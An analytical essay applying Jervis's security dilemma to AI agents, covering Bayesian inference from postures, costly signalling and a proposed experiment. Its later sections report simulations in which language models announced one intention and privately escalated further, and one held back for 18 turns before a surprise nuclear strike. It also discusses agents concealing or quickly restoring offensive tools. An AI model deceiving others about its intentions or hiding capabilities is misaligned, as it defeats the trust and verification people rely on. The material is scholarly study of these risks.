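# Making defensive AI agent capabilities distinguishable from offensive ones

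## What did Jervis argue about defensive and offensive postures?

The security dilemma is a situation in which the steps one party takes to become safer make others less safe. International relations scholars use it to explain why countries that would all prefer peace still arm against each other. No higher authority enforces agreements between states, so each has to protect itself, and what it buys to do so may frighten its neighbours into buying more. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the American political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) asked why the dilemma is severe in some periods and mild in others. A large part of his answer is that rivals who want only safety can largely escape it when the means of defence look different from the means of attack.

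An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks through tools such as a command line, a web browser or a payment account. Agents that work for different owners can face the same dilemma, because an agent equipped to protect one owner may look to the others like one equipped to attack them, and there may be no shared authority to settle the matter. Jervis wrote only about states, so applying his argument to agents is an inference. It is weakest for owners in the same country, who can turn to courts and police.

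### The British and German navies

In ordinary life, people can often protect themselves without alarming anyone. Jervis gives the examples of putting bars on the windows and moving to a safer neighbourhood, which should worry only criminals. This was harder for navies before the First World War. Britain depended on imports and held an overseas empire, so it needed a fleet strong enough to keep the sea lanes open. Such a fleet could also raid another country's coast, cut off its trade and isolate its colonies.

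When Germany began to build a powerful navy, the British objected that it could only be meant for use against them. Sir Edward Grey, the Foreign Secretary, told King Edward VII that with a superior fleet Germany could land its army and conquer Britain, whereas no British victory at sea would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls this position half correct. Germany's navy was indeed an instrument against Britain. But the Germans knew well that Britain could seize their colonies and trade in any quarrel, which the British often overlooked, so the British fleet was also a means of coercion, whether or not Britain intended it to be.

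Jervis calls a state that wants to keep what it has, and would not attack if it felt safe, a "status-quo power". A plainer name is *security-seeker*. An *aggressor* would attack for gain even if it felt safe. The security dilemma is most wasteful between two security-seekers, because neither would gain from the fight they are preparing for.

Jervis uses Rousseau's story of the stag hunt to explain why states do not simply agree to disarm. Hunters who work together catch a stag and all eat well. If one of them runs off after a rabbit, he gets a smaller meal and the rest get nothing. Every hunter would most like them all to hunt the stag. His second choice is to chase a rabbit alone, his third is for everyone to chase rabbits, and his last is to stay at his post while someone else leaves. Joint disarmament corresponds to catching the stag, and being disarmed among armed neighbours corresponds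 to staying at the post and getting nothing. The hunters may fail to catch the stag even though they all prefer it, because one who doubts the others will chase a rabbit, and if he voices his doubt he gives them a reason to doubt him. The Prisoner's Dilemma is harsher because each side does best by exploiting the other's restraint, and if the game is played only once, the rational move is to defect.

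Jervis lists many conditions that make cooperation more likely in either game. It helps if a state can survive being cheated, if war would be very damaging, if inspectors can check compliance, or if the parties can break one large bargain into a series of small ones. He writes that these "leave the heart of the problem untouched", because what protects one side still endangers the other. He then turns to two variables that affect this central problem.

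### The offence-defence balance and distinguishability

The *offence-defence balance* describes whether attacking or defending is easier for equal effort. Jervis splits it into two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than one dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. The second is whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike first or to wait.

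Jervis argues that where defence is cheaper than offence, a state that feels threatened by a rival's arms purchase can restore its safety with a smaller one. The rival's reply will be smaller again, and the arms race settles down. Jervis gives no figures, but invented ones show the mechanism. Suppose one side buys ten units of arms and its rival needs six to feel as safe as before. Those six alarm the first side in the same proportion, so it buys 3.6 more, the rival answers with 2.16, and the race dies out as their combined purchases approach 25 units. If the rival had needed twelve units, every reply would be larger than the last and the race would have no natural end.

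In the 1914 crisis, each general staff had reason to hurry because it believed that whichever army moved first could disrupt the other's mobilisation and gain a lead the enemy could not make up. Naval commanders, by contrast, knew that submarines, mines and coastal forts made attacking a fleet in harbour hopeless, so each navy prepared to defend itself when war broke out. The generals were wrong, because trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage on land. Had they known this, Jervis argues, they would have rushed to their own trenches, and all of them could have done so without threatening anyone.

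His other variable is *distinguishability*, meaning how easily an observer can tell a posture fit only for defence from one fit for attack. Jervis gives it the greater weight. He says a defensive advantage can only ease the dilemma, whereas a difference between offensive and defensive stances "comes close to abolishing it". In the invented example, cheaper defence shrinks the rival's reply from twelve units to six, but six units still cause alarm. A purchase that cannot threaten the rival gives it no reason to reply, so no arms race starts.

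Jervis writes "close to" because some dangers remain even when everyone can tell defensive arms from offensive ones. A neighbour whose arms are defensive today may acquire a new government with new aims. And if attack is much easier than defence, conquest is still possible, and a state that only wants security may find defensive arms too expensive and buy offensive ones instead.

### Four worlds

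Since each variable can go either way, Jervis combines them into a table of four possible worlds.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive postures look alike** | "Doubly dangerous" | A security dilemma, but all sides may still be able to feel safe at once |
| **Offensive and defensive postures look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; an attacker's preparations give warning | "Doubly stable" |

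The top left cell is the worst for security-seekers. They buy the same weapons as aggressors, because no other kind exists, and they behave like aggressors, because attacking is the best way to protect what they have. Arms races are likely, and a crisis easily turns into a war. Jervis places Europe before 1914 near this cell, though he admits that his theory cannot easily explain how the same powers got through several earlier crises without fighting. The nuclear version would be two countries with vulnerable missiles aimed at each other's missiles, where a first strike may leave the other side with no missiles to fire back.

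In the top-right case, offensive and defensive postures look alike but defence is easier, so states are under less pressure. A state's new arms add more to its own security than they take from its neighbour's. The neighbour cannot infer intentions from the kind of weapon, though it can infer something from the amount of spending, and it can safely react slowly. Jervis thinks most periods of history come closest to this case. Fortifications usually made defence easier, but the armies and mobile guns behind them could support an attack.

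The bottom left cell has security problems but no security dilemma. A security-seeker can buy defences that threaten nobody and watch for signs that others are buying something else. It has to watch closely because attack is easier than defence, and if the advantage is large enough, even a security-seeker may strike first to avoid defeat. Jervis offers only a hypothetical example. Suppose two nuclear powers keep their missiles on submarines, and techniques for hunting submarines work very well. The missiles don't threaten the other side's missiles, but the hunting equipment does. Either country could show restraint by leaving the other's submarines alone, but it would be strongly tempted to hunt them, since success would free its own cities from the threat of retaliation.

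In the bottom right cell, a state that only wants security has no reason to acquire offensive forces, and an aggressor reveals its intentions by acquiring them. Two nuclear powers that relied on undetectable submarines would come close to this case. Jervis claims that Europe in the first decade of the twentieth century would have too, if its leaders had understood the technology they already owned, such as machine guns. Their actual beliefs put Europe in the opposite corner of the table.

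That last claim is doubtful, because a few pages earlier Jervis writes that for most of the period between 1871 and 1914 nobody could have distinguished the weapons and strategies for holding territory in Europe from those for taking it. The two passages are consistent only if the difference emerged late in that period. His evidence for the later years concerns the strength of the defence and does not show that a French observer could have told a defensive German army from an offensive one.

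### What distinguishability makes possible

Jervis argues that being able to tell defensive postures from offensive ones has three benefits, assuming defence is at least as strong as offence. One is that states seeking only security can recognise one another, because they buy defences that would not satisfy an aggressor. Fewer conflicts then start because one side wrongly believes the other wants to expand, although it is harder to determine how much an observer can safely infer from a purchase.

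Jervis also argues that states get warning of an attack when offensive weapons can be told apart from defensive ones. An aggressor has to develop and deploy offensive weapons before it can use them. If this work takes time and cannot be hidden, the aggressor's neighbours can respond before the attack, so they do not need to keep large forces ready in the meantime. Jervis thinks both conditions almost always hold for weapons procurement. Neither obviously holds for software, which an owner can copy or reconfigure privately within minutes.

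The remaining benefit is arms control. If every state accepts the status quo, they can agree to ban the weapons that are useful for attack. President Franklin Roosevelt told the Geneva disarmament conference in 1933 that removing the weapons that make a successful attack possible would automatically make defences impregnable. The closest example of such an agreement that Jervis finds is the Washington naval settlement of 1922. Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. This left the Japanese fleet too weak to win far from home, and an American fleet crossing the ocean would have had no protected bases. A Japanese diplomat later described his country's principle as "a strength insufficient for attack and adequate for defense".

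It is a good example, but Jervis gives only one other, the treaty that limited American and Soviet defences against ballistic missiles. He concludes from this scarcity that either states are not always willing to guarantee each other's safety, or offensive weapons are hard to tell from defensive ones.

### The marks of a defensive weapon

Jervis argued that defence essentially means keeping the other side out of one's own territory, so a purely defensive weapon can do this but cannot enter the other side's territory.

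Immobility is the clearest sign of a defensive posture. A committee of military experts at an interwar disarmament conference held that armaments which could not move under their own power, or could move only after long delay, were fit only for defending a state's own territory. A country that relied on forts and immovable guns, with only enough soldiers to staff them, could do little to threaten its neighbours. Barriers are also defensive. Russia built its railways to a broader gauge than its neighbours used, which hindered an invader's supply trains and would have equally hindered those of a Russian army advancing abroad. Systems that warn of an attack are defensive too.

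Jervis also counted forces that fight well only at home as defensive. Citizen militias may lack both the training and the will for conquest. Guerrillas depend on help from civilians, who will give it against a foreign invader but are much less likely to give it to guerrillas fighting abroad. Passive resistance is the extreme case, since a large crowd would find it very hard to cross a border and hold a sit-in in another country.

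Jervis argued that limited mobility makes a weapon more useful for defence than for attack, but does not settle whether the weapon is defensive. Anti-aircraft missiles, for example, seem defensive because they have to wait for the enemy's aircraft to come to them, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences that covered the battlefield.

Jervis also names two signs that a weapon or strategy is offensive. The first is dependence on surprise, which is almost always offensive. This is the reasoning behind the common ban on carrying concealed weapons. The second is being especially good at breaking fortifications, which is of great value to an attacker. A defender can want such weapons too, since well-handled French tanks might have stopped the German invasion of 1940. But France would not have needed tanks if Germany had had none, while Germany would have needed them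 regardless, because nothing else could get through the French lines. The test is therefore whether a party would still want the weapon if its rival had none.

These marks describe what a weapon does in a particular setting, and a change of setting can reverse them. Peace between two nuclear powers depends on each being able to destroy the other's cities in retaliation. A system that shields one side's cities would let that side attack without fear of retaliation, so Jervis counts city defences as offensive and missiles aimed at cities as defensive. The marks also don't show whether a weapon's owner has aggressive aims. Hitler built a line of forts, as the French did, and his foreign minister expected the German forts to keep France out while Germany dealt with central Europe.

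### Guns at the stern

Jervis's example of armed merchant ships shows both the use and the limits of a visible restriction. Before the United States entered the First World War, according to Jervis, President Woodrow Wilson wanted American merchant ships to carry guns only at the stern, so that they could not start a fight. A stern gun helps a ship fleeing an enemy behind it, but not one chasing a ship ahead. The British armed their merchant ships on similar reasoning. According to the notes to a wartime letter from Commodore Guy R. Gaunt, British Naval Attaché at Washington, a crew that sighted a submarine was supposed to flee, and only a stern gun would then be of any use.

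American officials had already tried to turn the distinction into a procedure. Armed foreign merchant ships were calling at American ports, and a neutral country had to treat them as either traders or warships. *The Status of Armed Merchant Vessels*, a comment in the American Journal of International Law, describes the State Department's rule of September 1914. A merchant ship could carry guns for defence and remain a merchant ship, but officials would presume that any guns were for attack until the owners proved otherwise. They investigated each ship separately, examining the calibre, number and position of its guns and the quantity of ammunition, but also its crew, fuel and speed, and whether its cargo and passengers were normal for its trade. The ship could not leave until officials were satisfied. James Brown Scott, in *Armed Merchant Ships*, conceded that it was hard to tell a defensive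 gun from an offensive one, but thought the circumstances of a case could decide it, because the two purposes call for different armament.

Sixteen months later that confidence had weakened. A German memorandum in State Department files cites a note of January 1916 in which Robert Lansing, the Secretary of State, told the British ambassador that all arming of merchant ships now seemed offensive. Germany had an interest in quoting the note, but the change of view still makes sense. The likely opponent was now a submarine, which a small gun could sink when it surfaced, so the same gun in the same place could now be used to attack. Jervis does not rely on Wilson's scheme, and remarks that it cannot be applied to more common kinds of armament.

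### "According to which end of it you are looking at"

The longest attempt to distinguish offensive weapons from defensive ones took place in Geneva in 1932, at a League of Nations conference on reducing armaments. In April the delegates adopted two resolutions proposed by Sir John Simon, the British Foreign Secretary, whose account of them appears in Hansard (1932), the record of the British Parliament. The delegates approved "qualitative disarmament", which meant banning selected classes of weapon rather than limiting numbers, and told expert commissions to identify the weapons that were most specifically offensive, most effective against national defence or most threatening to civilians.

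Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman active in the disarmament talks of the period, thought it hopeless to try to separate offensive weapons from defensive ones. Jervis quotes him as saying that a weapon is one or the other "according to which end of it you are looking at". The French foreign minister agreed, and added that the only way to learn what arms were for was to examine the intentions of the country that held them. If that is right, distinguishability is useless, because a rival cannot see those intentions.

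Simon replied that even without a fine line, there were "stretches of territory on either side" that practical people could clearly tell apart. Jervis sides with Simon but concedes much to Madariaga. He says that no simple definition is possible and that in many cases no judgment can be reached, but that one can often ask "whether a weapon is more useful in attack or in defense".

The experts' record in the following weeks gives each man some support. At the end of May, the American delegate Gibson telegraphed Washington that the British would count armoured vehicles of more than 25 tons as offensive. The French would count only tanks of about 70 tons, arguing that nothing lighter could be used against permanent fortifications. This puzzled Gibson, who had understood the French to hold that medium tanks were offensive and the heaviest ones defensive, since the heaviest could not travel far.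 Jervis would later accept both the ability to break fortifications as a mark of an offensive weapon and limited mobility as a mark of a defensive one, and a very heavy tank has both.

Gibson also relayed a blunter explanation for the deadlock from the American officer on the technical committee, who blamed his colleagues' political preoccupations. The countries defeated in the First World War wanted to abolish whatever the peace treaties had denied them, while Britain feared restrictions on its lighter vehicles. A British policy statement that July, also in Hansard, partly supports his account. The government would give up tanks above 20 tons. It argued that lighter tanks were not specifically offensive, because they had thin armour and crossed trenches badly, and that a small volunteer army needed them anyway. The engineering argument may well be sound, but it also protected the tanks Britain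 wanted to keep.

Other commissions did no better. The air commission voted down, by 22 to 7, a German proposal to class all military aviation as offensive, then resolved that all air armaments could be used offensively to some extent, according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Air Armaments* (1932). The wireless dispatch *Disarmament Overtures* reported that the naval experts only recorded their differences over capital ships, aircraft carriers and submarines. By 7 June the land committee had admitted that it could not agree unanimously on whether any single weapon was offensive, the Auckland Star's *Land Armaments* (1932) reported.

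One committee did reach unanimous agreement, by focusing on the danger to civilians. The League of Nations' *Chemical and Bacteriological Weapons* (1932) starts by noting that chemicals become weapons only through how people use them, since the same substances and much of the same equipment have peaceful uses. Most members thought chemical weapons were specifically offensive, while others thought them equally effective in attack and defence. But all of them agreed that gas threatens civilians because nobody can control it once it is released, so they saw no point in arguing about whether it was specifically offensive.

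The failure at Geneva is strong evidence against treaties that need a threshold, but weaker evidence against Simon's point. Jervis notes that most nations at the interwar conferences agreed that heavy tanks and heavy mobile guns were particularly valuable to a state planning an attack, but they could not agree on the tonnage at which "heavy" began. A ban needs such a figure, and every government will want it set just above its own equipment. A state acting alone to reassure its neighbours does not need one, because it can choose arms so clearly defensive that the exact threshold does not matter.

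### Terms for AI agents

The signs Jervis used to distinguish defensive weapons from offensive ones depend on a weapon having a weight, a range, and a physical location. An AI agent has none of these in the ordinary sense, so applying his argument to agents requires a few new terms.

An agent's *capability* is what its underlying model can do if nothing stops it, such as writing an exploit (code that uses a software flaw to gain access or cause an effect the system's owner did not allow). Its *permissions* are what its tools, credentials and network access let it do. Two companies might run the same model, one in an agent that can only read the company's own server logs and the other in an agent that can connect to any machine on the internet. The two agents have the same capability, but other organisations would have much more reason to worry about the second.

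The *boundary* separates the systems or assets an agent's owner controls from everyone else's. It replaces the frontier in Jervis's test, and it can enclose bank accounts or rented computing power as well as a network. *Posture* means an agent's capabilities, permissions and standing instructions taken together, as another party could observe them. The port officials of 1914 judged something similar when they asked about a ship's fuel and passengers as well as its guns.

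The words "as another party could observe them" matter because Jervis tends to conflate whether the means of protection also provide the means of attack with whether anyone can tell the difference. A fort cannot advance on a neighbour, and the neighbour can see that. But an agent's permissions are settings on its owner's machines, where outsiders normally cannot look, so the owner might remove every means of attack and still alarm others as much as before.

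## How much can an observer learn from a defensive posture?

Jervis thought that states seeking only security could recognise one another by the arms they bought. How much a purchase reveals about a state's aims depends on how likely aggressors are to make it too. If aggressors build forts as readily as security-seekers do, neighbours learn nothing about a state's aims from seeing it build one. Observers can calculate how much to infer from a purchase using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives.

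Suppose one AI agent is observing another, which may belong to a security-seeker or to an aggressor. Let *p* be the chance, before the observer looks, that the other agent is a security-seeker. Let *a* be the chance that a security-seeker adopts a defence-only posture, and *b* the chance that an aggressor does. Security-seekers with a defence-only posture then make up a share *pa* of all the agents the observer might be facing, and aggressors with the same posture make up (1 − *p*)*b*. Once the observer has seen a defence-only posture, the chance that it is facing a security-seeker is

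$$\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b}$$

The table uses invented values of *a* and *b*, and an observer who starts at even odds (*p* = 0.5).

| *a* | *b* | Chance of a security-seeker, after seeing a defence-only posture | Chance of an aggressor, after seeing offensive tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.56 |

An observer learns nothing from an agent's posture if both types disarm equally often. If security-seekers disarm nine times as often as aggressors, either posture is strong evidence of the agent's type. In the last row, 70% of security-seekers and 90% of aggressors keep offensive tools, so finding such tools raises the probability of hostility only from 0.5 to about 0.56. An observer that treated every armed agent as an enemy would misjudge 44% of them.

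The observer's initial belief also matters. A defence-only posture multiplies the odds that the other agent is a security-seeker by *a*/*b*, which is 9 in the middle row. An observer that initially put the probability at one in ten would therefore move to even odds.

### Why security-seekers keep offensive tools

In practice *a* may be well below 1. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (Glaser, 1997), a reappraisal of Jervis's article, gives four reasons why a state that wants only security might still buy offensive arms. Attack may be much easier than defence. The state may have promised to protect allies. It may need to retake territory lost at the start of a war. It may also want to deter an enemy from starting a war by threatening a counter-attack. Some of these reasons plausibly carry over to AI agents. A security company's agent may have to protect clients' networks as well as its own,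 and an owner may want an agent that can recover stolen funds. Each motive lowers *a* and makes offensive tools weaker evidence of hostility.

Glaser calls a state "greedy" if it would expand for reasons other than security, which makes it an aggressor in the sense used here. He avoids the words "aggressive" and "expansionist" because a state may also seize territory out of fear. A state can have either motive, both or neither, so he distinguishes four types. The distinction affects how an observer should respond. Glaser (2024) writes in *Fear Factor* that the standard advice is to deter a greedy state, but that an insecure state is harder to deal with because the arms that would deter it may also frighten it.

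Glaser also finds a gap in Jervis's account of how fear grows. Jervis observed that states often cannot infer motives from another state's forces, and so tend to assume the worst. Glaser replies that assuming the worst is a logical error, because a purchase that carries no information should leave the observer's estimate unchanged, as in the first row of the table. He adds that this error leads to needlessly provocative policies.

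Glaser draws on Andrew Kydd, a political scientist who models trust between states, for an explanation that does not depend on this error. A state that seeks only security knows that it is harmless, and may think its neighbour knows this too. It would then see no defensive reason for the neighbour to buy offensive arms, so a neighbour that buys them looks greedy.

Suppose security-seekers adopt a defence-only posture 90% of the time when they feel safe and 30% of the time when they are afraid, while aggressors do so 10% of the time. Under the formula, an observer that sees offensive tools and knows its neighbour is afraid will put the chance of hostility at 0.56. The estimate rises to 0.69 if the observer thinks the neighbour is as likely to feel safe as afraid, and to 0.9 if it is sure the neighbour feels safe. The neighbour may be equally afraid in all three cases. An owner that assumes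 everyone can see its agent is harmless will therefore tend to overestimate others' hostility.

### When an aggressor will imitate a security-seeker

An aggressor gains by looking harmless if the observer then lowers its guard. In exchange, it gives up whatever it could have taken in the meantime and must later spend effort rearming. Imitation is therefore worthwhile when the aggressor gives up little and can rearm quickly. An owner who deletes an agent's exploits but can restore them from a backup ten minutes later has given up almost nothing. Aggressors will do this as readily as anyone, so *b* rises towards *a* and the posture stops being informative. An aggressor will not imitate if restraint means permanently losing a valuable opportunity, or if rearming takes so long that the observer would notice and respond before an attack.

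Concealment weakens the evidence in the same way. Suppose only one aggressor in ten really gives up its offensive tools, but half of the others hide theirs. Then 55% of aggressors look defensive to the observer, and the 0.9 in the middle row of the table falls to 0.62. A later section covers the technical question of how an agent could prove that it lacks offensive tools.

Postures can also be uninformative when nobody is pretending. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that when defence has the advantage, every state has reason to adopt defensive capabilities, so a state has to make large concessions to reveal good intentions. He concludes that states can show their motives without endangering themselves only when offence and defence look different and neither has the advantage. This qualifies Jervis's claim that an aggressor reveals itself in the "doubly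 stable" world. The danger is limited, though, because an aggressor with only forts cannot invade its neighbours. They learn little about its aims, but they are safe for as long as it would take to rearm.

### Kydd's model of reassurance

If easy restraint proves nothing, a security-seeker needs restraint that an aggressor would not want to copy. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) uses a mathematical model of such "costly signals" to show that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

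*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) explains the model with simple payoffs. Two players each know their own type but not the other's. They simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect, see the result, and choose again.

| | Both cooperate | Player defects alone | Both defect | Player cooperates alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Security-seeker** | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
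| **Aggressor** | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

The security-seeker has the preferences of Rousseau's stag hunters, and the aggressor has those of a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Both lose the same amount if the other side exploits them. But the aggressor gives up more by cooperating, because it also misses a gain whenever it could have exploited the other side.

The first round is a trial in which every payoff is multiplied by a number *s*, so *s* = 0.5 means half stakes. The second round is played for full stakes. If *s* is very small, an aggressor may cooperate in the trial to exploit a trusting partner afterwards. If *s* is very large, a suspicious security-seeker will not risk cooperating. In a range between these extremes, security-seekers cooperate and aggressors defect, so *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, and each player learns the other's type from a single round.

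The payoffs determine where the range lies. Suppose everyone expects security-seekers to cooperate in the trial and aggressors to defect, and treats the other player accordingly in the second round. An aggressor that defects at once expects to gain 2*sp*, because with probability *p* its partner is a security-seeker that it can exploit for 2*s*, but nobody trusts it after that. An aggressor that imitates a security-seeker expects *s*(2*p* − 1) from the trial and 2*p* from exploiting its partner in the second round. Defecting at once is better if *s* > 2*p*. By the same comparison, a security-seeker will always cooperate if *p* is at least one half, and otherwise only if *s* < 2*p*/(1 − 2*p*).

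With *p* at one third, the trial stakes must therefore lie between two thirds of the final stakes and twice the final stakes. With *p* at 0.1, they must lie between 0.2 and 0.25 of the final stakes. Kydd concluded that security-seekers can always find a suitable signal, however mistrustful they are initially, and the formula supports this because the range never closes completely. But the range is narrow for very suspicious players, and outside the model they would have to choose stakes within it without knowing each other's payoffs.

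For an AI agent, the trial might be a period of working without some offensive tool. The tool would have to be valuable enough that an aggressor would rather use it now than wait for a better chance. If the owner switches off a tool that the agent was not going to need then, the trial's *s* is close to zero.

The confidence an observer needs depends on how much it could lose. With the payoffs in the table, a security-seeker playing a single round does best to cooperate if it believes the probability that its partner is also a security-seeker is above 0.5. If being exploited meant a loss of 10 instead of 1, that probability would have to exceed 0.91. Even the informative posture in the earlier example left the observer at 0.9, which would then be slightly too low.

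### How people respond to the signal

Offensive realists, a school of international relations scholars, reject this optimism. They hold that states can almost never be confident of each other's intentions. In *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, Rosato (2026) presents a structural realist theory that is similarly bleak. He argues that great powers are always in the security dilemma and that it almost invariably makes them compete. Yoder and Haynes reply that a rational state cannot ignore a signal that security-seekers send more often than aggressors do. They also tested whether real people respond to such signals.

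At Purdue University, 321 people, almost all undergraduates, played the game for money in random pairs. Each player learned their own type and the chance that their partner was a security-seeker, which was one third, one half or two thirds. The trial stakes ranged from 0.2 to 2 times the final stakes.

As Kydd predicted, cooperation was a more informative signal when the stakes were higher. At the lowest stakes, security-seekers sent fewer than 60% of all cooperative signals, little more than the 50% expected if both types had cooperated equally often. At the highest stakes, they sent nearly 85%. Pairs of security-seekers were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the trial stakes were intermediate.

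However, reassurance failed in the laboratory far more often than the model predicts. When players started with a one-in-three chance that their partner was a security-seeker, pairs of security-seekers ended up in conflict 60 to 80% of the time, even at intermediate stakes. Initial distrust remained a serious obstacle, although in theory a well-chosen trial should overcome any amount of it. Offensive realism may therefore describe people better than it describes rational players.

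### Language models in a game of attack or wait

Researchers have not yet tested the same question with AI agents. The closest match to the security dilemma is *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), in which language models played a repeated game with two possible moves, attack or do nothing. The game ended as soon as anyone attacked. Chupilkin ran 20 games for each of four models (OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini) in each of four versions of the game, 320 in all.

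The prompt gave agents a ranking of outcomes instead of numbers. Attacking while the other agent did nothing ranked first, mutual restraint second, mutual attack third, and doing nothing while the other attacked last. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, so an agent's only reason to wait is the hope of continued peace.

In the baseline version, two agents played without knowing how long the game would last. Chupilkin then changed one feature at a time, either adding a third agent, telling the agents the game would last exactly ten periods, or letting them post non-binding public messages.

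| Version | Games ending in war | Wars starting in the first period |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 52 of 80 (65%) | 51 |
| Three agents | 65 of 80 (81.3%) | 59 |
| Known end after ten periods | 80 of 80 (100%) | 60 |
| Public messages | 34 of 80 (42.5%) | 33 |

The result for a known end fits backward induction. In the last period there is no future peace to protect, so both sides should attack. That makes war in the tenth period certain, so restraint in the ninth has no purpose either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Several agents wrote out this argument before attacking. Every version stopped after ten periods at most, so the versions differed only in what the agents knew about the end.

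Some of the increase with three agents comes from having three chances for somebody to attack. But individual agents also attacked more often. Chupilkin's counts imply that 79 of 160 agents (49%) attacked in the baseline and 149 of 240 (62%) in the three-agent games.

The models also differed greatly. Across all versions of the game, 96.3% of GPT-5's games ended in war, compared with 32.5% of Sonnet's. Sonnet never attacked in the baseline or when it could send messages, but all its games with a known end finished in war.

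Chupilkin credits the effect of messages to signalling and reciprocity, but the timing makes this doubtful. Agents could not read each other's messages until the following period. With messages, the number of wars fell from 52 to 34, and the number of first-period wars fell from 51 to 33. Both fell by 18, so the whole reduction came before any agent had read a message. The prompt, which told agents that a public channel existed, is a more likely cause. Agents may have expected talk to make peace last, or the mention of a channel may have made the game sound more cooperative.

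The design has other limits for this question. Every agent received the same ranking, under which it would gain by attacking a peaceful partner. All of them were therefore aggressors by the definition used here, and there was no hidden type to infer. The prompt did not explain how payoffs added up over several periods, so agents had to decide for themselves how much continued peace was worth. And because the only moves were to attack or do nothing, an agent could not protect itself without hurting the other. The war rates show that the models respond to the structure of a game, but they do not measure how the models would respond to a defensive posture.

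### How models read each other's signals

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) offers some evidence about how models interpret one another. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn a model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action that did not have to match the announcement.

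Announcements matched actions about 70% of the time on average, but the rate varied with the level of escalation. When Claude chose low-level actions, it did as it had announced 84% of the time. In the middle range of escalation it went further than announced 70% of the time, and at the highest levels 60%. Its opponents could see this record but did not adapt, and they rated Claude's announcements "highly credible" about as often as GPT-5.2's. Kydd's model explains why this was a mistake. Behaving well when little is at stake requires little sacrifice, so observers can learn little from it about what a player will do when the stakes rise.

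GPT-5.2 also misread why Claude's actions differed from its words. It attributed the difference to "poor self-calibration", meaning that Claude could not judge or control its own escalation. Payne thinks GPT-5.2 was projecting its own preference for consistency onto a rival that had chosen to be inconsistent.

Restraint did not reassure opponents either. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually said it would show restraint and then did, and opponents concluded that they could safely escalate. In one game with a deadline, it showed restraint for 18 turns and then chose a large nuclear attack. Its opponent, Gemini, had just predicted a conventional move, citing that restraint. Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 planned the deception. It made no difference to Gemini, because GPT-5.2's earlier restraint had not reduced its ability to attack.

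The simulation also randomly replaced some actions with more aggressive ones and notified only the player whose action had changed. The other side could not tell these accidents from deliberate escalation. An observer of real AI agents would have the same difficulty when a bug or misconfigured tool caused a hostile act, and so may learn nothing about the owner's aims from a single such act.

In a scenario about fear of a first strike, Claude came close to describing Jervis's problem. It wrote that both sides might be "misreading defensive preparations as offensive first-strike positioning", and it chose to de-escalate. In another game it recognised the same kind of spiral but escalated sharply. The models can evidently describe a security dilemma, but doing so does not reliably change how they act.

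Payne's players judged intentions both from conduct and from the scenarios, which described the rival leaders' temperaments. One briefing called its leader unpredictable. The available actions ranged from surrender to nuclear launch, so the signals were about how far a player would go rather than what kind of arms it held.

### The experiment that is missing

Neither study let agents choose between defensive and offensive arms, and no published experiment with language models appears to have done so in a way that tests Jervis's argument. Some other papers come close. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) concerns how the language of a prompt affects a model's willingness to recommend a nuclear strike. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) evaluates models in arms-control scenarios, which could include related choices.

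The missing test would add a stage before the first chance to attack. Each agent would be either a security-seeker or an aggressor, with the payoffs that Yoder and Haynes used. Knowing its own type and the chance *p* that the other was a security-seeker, each agent would choose a shield or a sword. A shield would reduce the damage from an attack but could not be used to attack. A sword could be used to attack and would also give some protection, so that a frightened security-seeker would have a reason to choose one. The agents would then play the attack-or-wait game.

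The experiment has two versions, identical except that agents in the visible version learn what the other bought before play begins, and agents in the hidden version do not. If Jervis is right, security-seekers should buy shields more often in the visible version, and agents that own swords should attack less often when they can see that the other side has a shield.

Two agents with shields cannot fight, so wars would become rarer even if no agent had learned anything about another's intentions. As well as counting wars, the experimenter should therefore run games in which a program assigns the arms. The visible and hidden versions would then contain exactly the same weapons, so any difference in attacks must come from what the agents know. But agents cannot infer an owner's type from assigned arms, so these games would measure only the reassurance of knowing that the other side cannot attack.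 The games with free choice would show whether agents draw conclusions about motives.

Those games would also give *a* and *b* directly, as the shares of security-seekers and aggressors that buy shields. The experimenter could ask each agent how likely the other is to be a security-seeker, before and after it sees the other's purchase, and compare the change with the one Bayes' rule implies. When the purchase is a sword, the difference would measure how far the agent assumes the worst, the error that Glaser criticised.

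Two variations would make the test more relevant to software. The first would let agents exchange a shield for a sword during the game, after a delay of zero, one or several periods. If the swap is immediate, aggressors should buy shields as often as security-seekers do, so shields should stop reassuring anyone. The second would vary whether an agent knows that its own choice has been seen. In *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2025) conclude from their models that public misperceptions eventually give way to cooperation, while private ones can trap both sides in conflict. Posting both purchases on a shared record might therefore work better than letting each agent inspect the other in secret.

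Small details of the set-up could obscure the effect. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, ran a 14-day war game with a small open model, Mistral-7B. Lowering the temperature (which controls how random the model's output is) from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48%, and adding fewer than 50 words asking the model to think about de-escalation cut it by 57%. The visible and hidden versions should therefore use the same temperature and nearly identical prompts, and some games should replace loaded words such as "attack" and "shield" with neutral labels.

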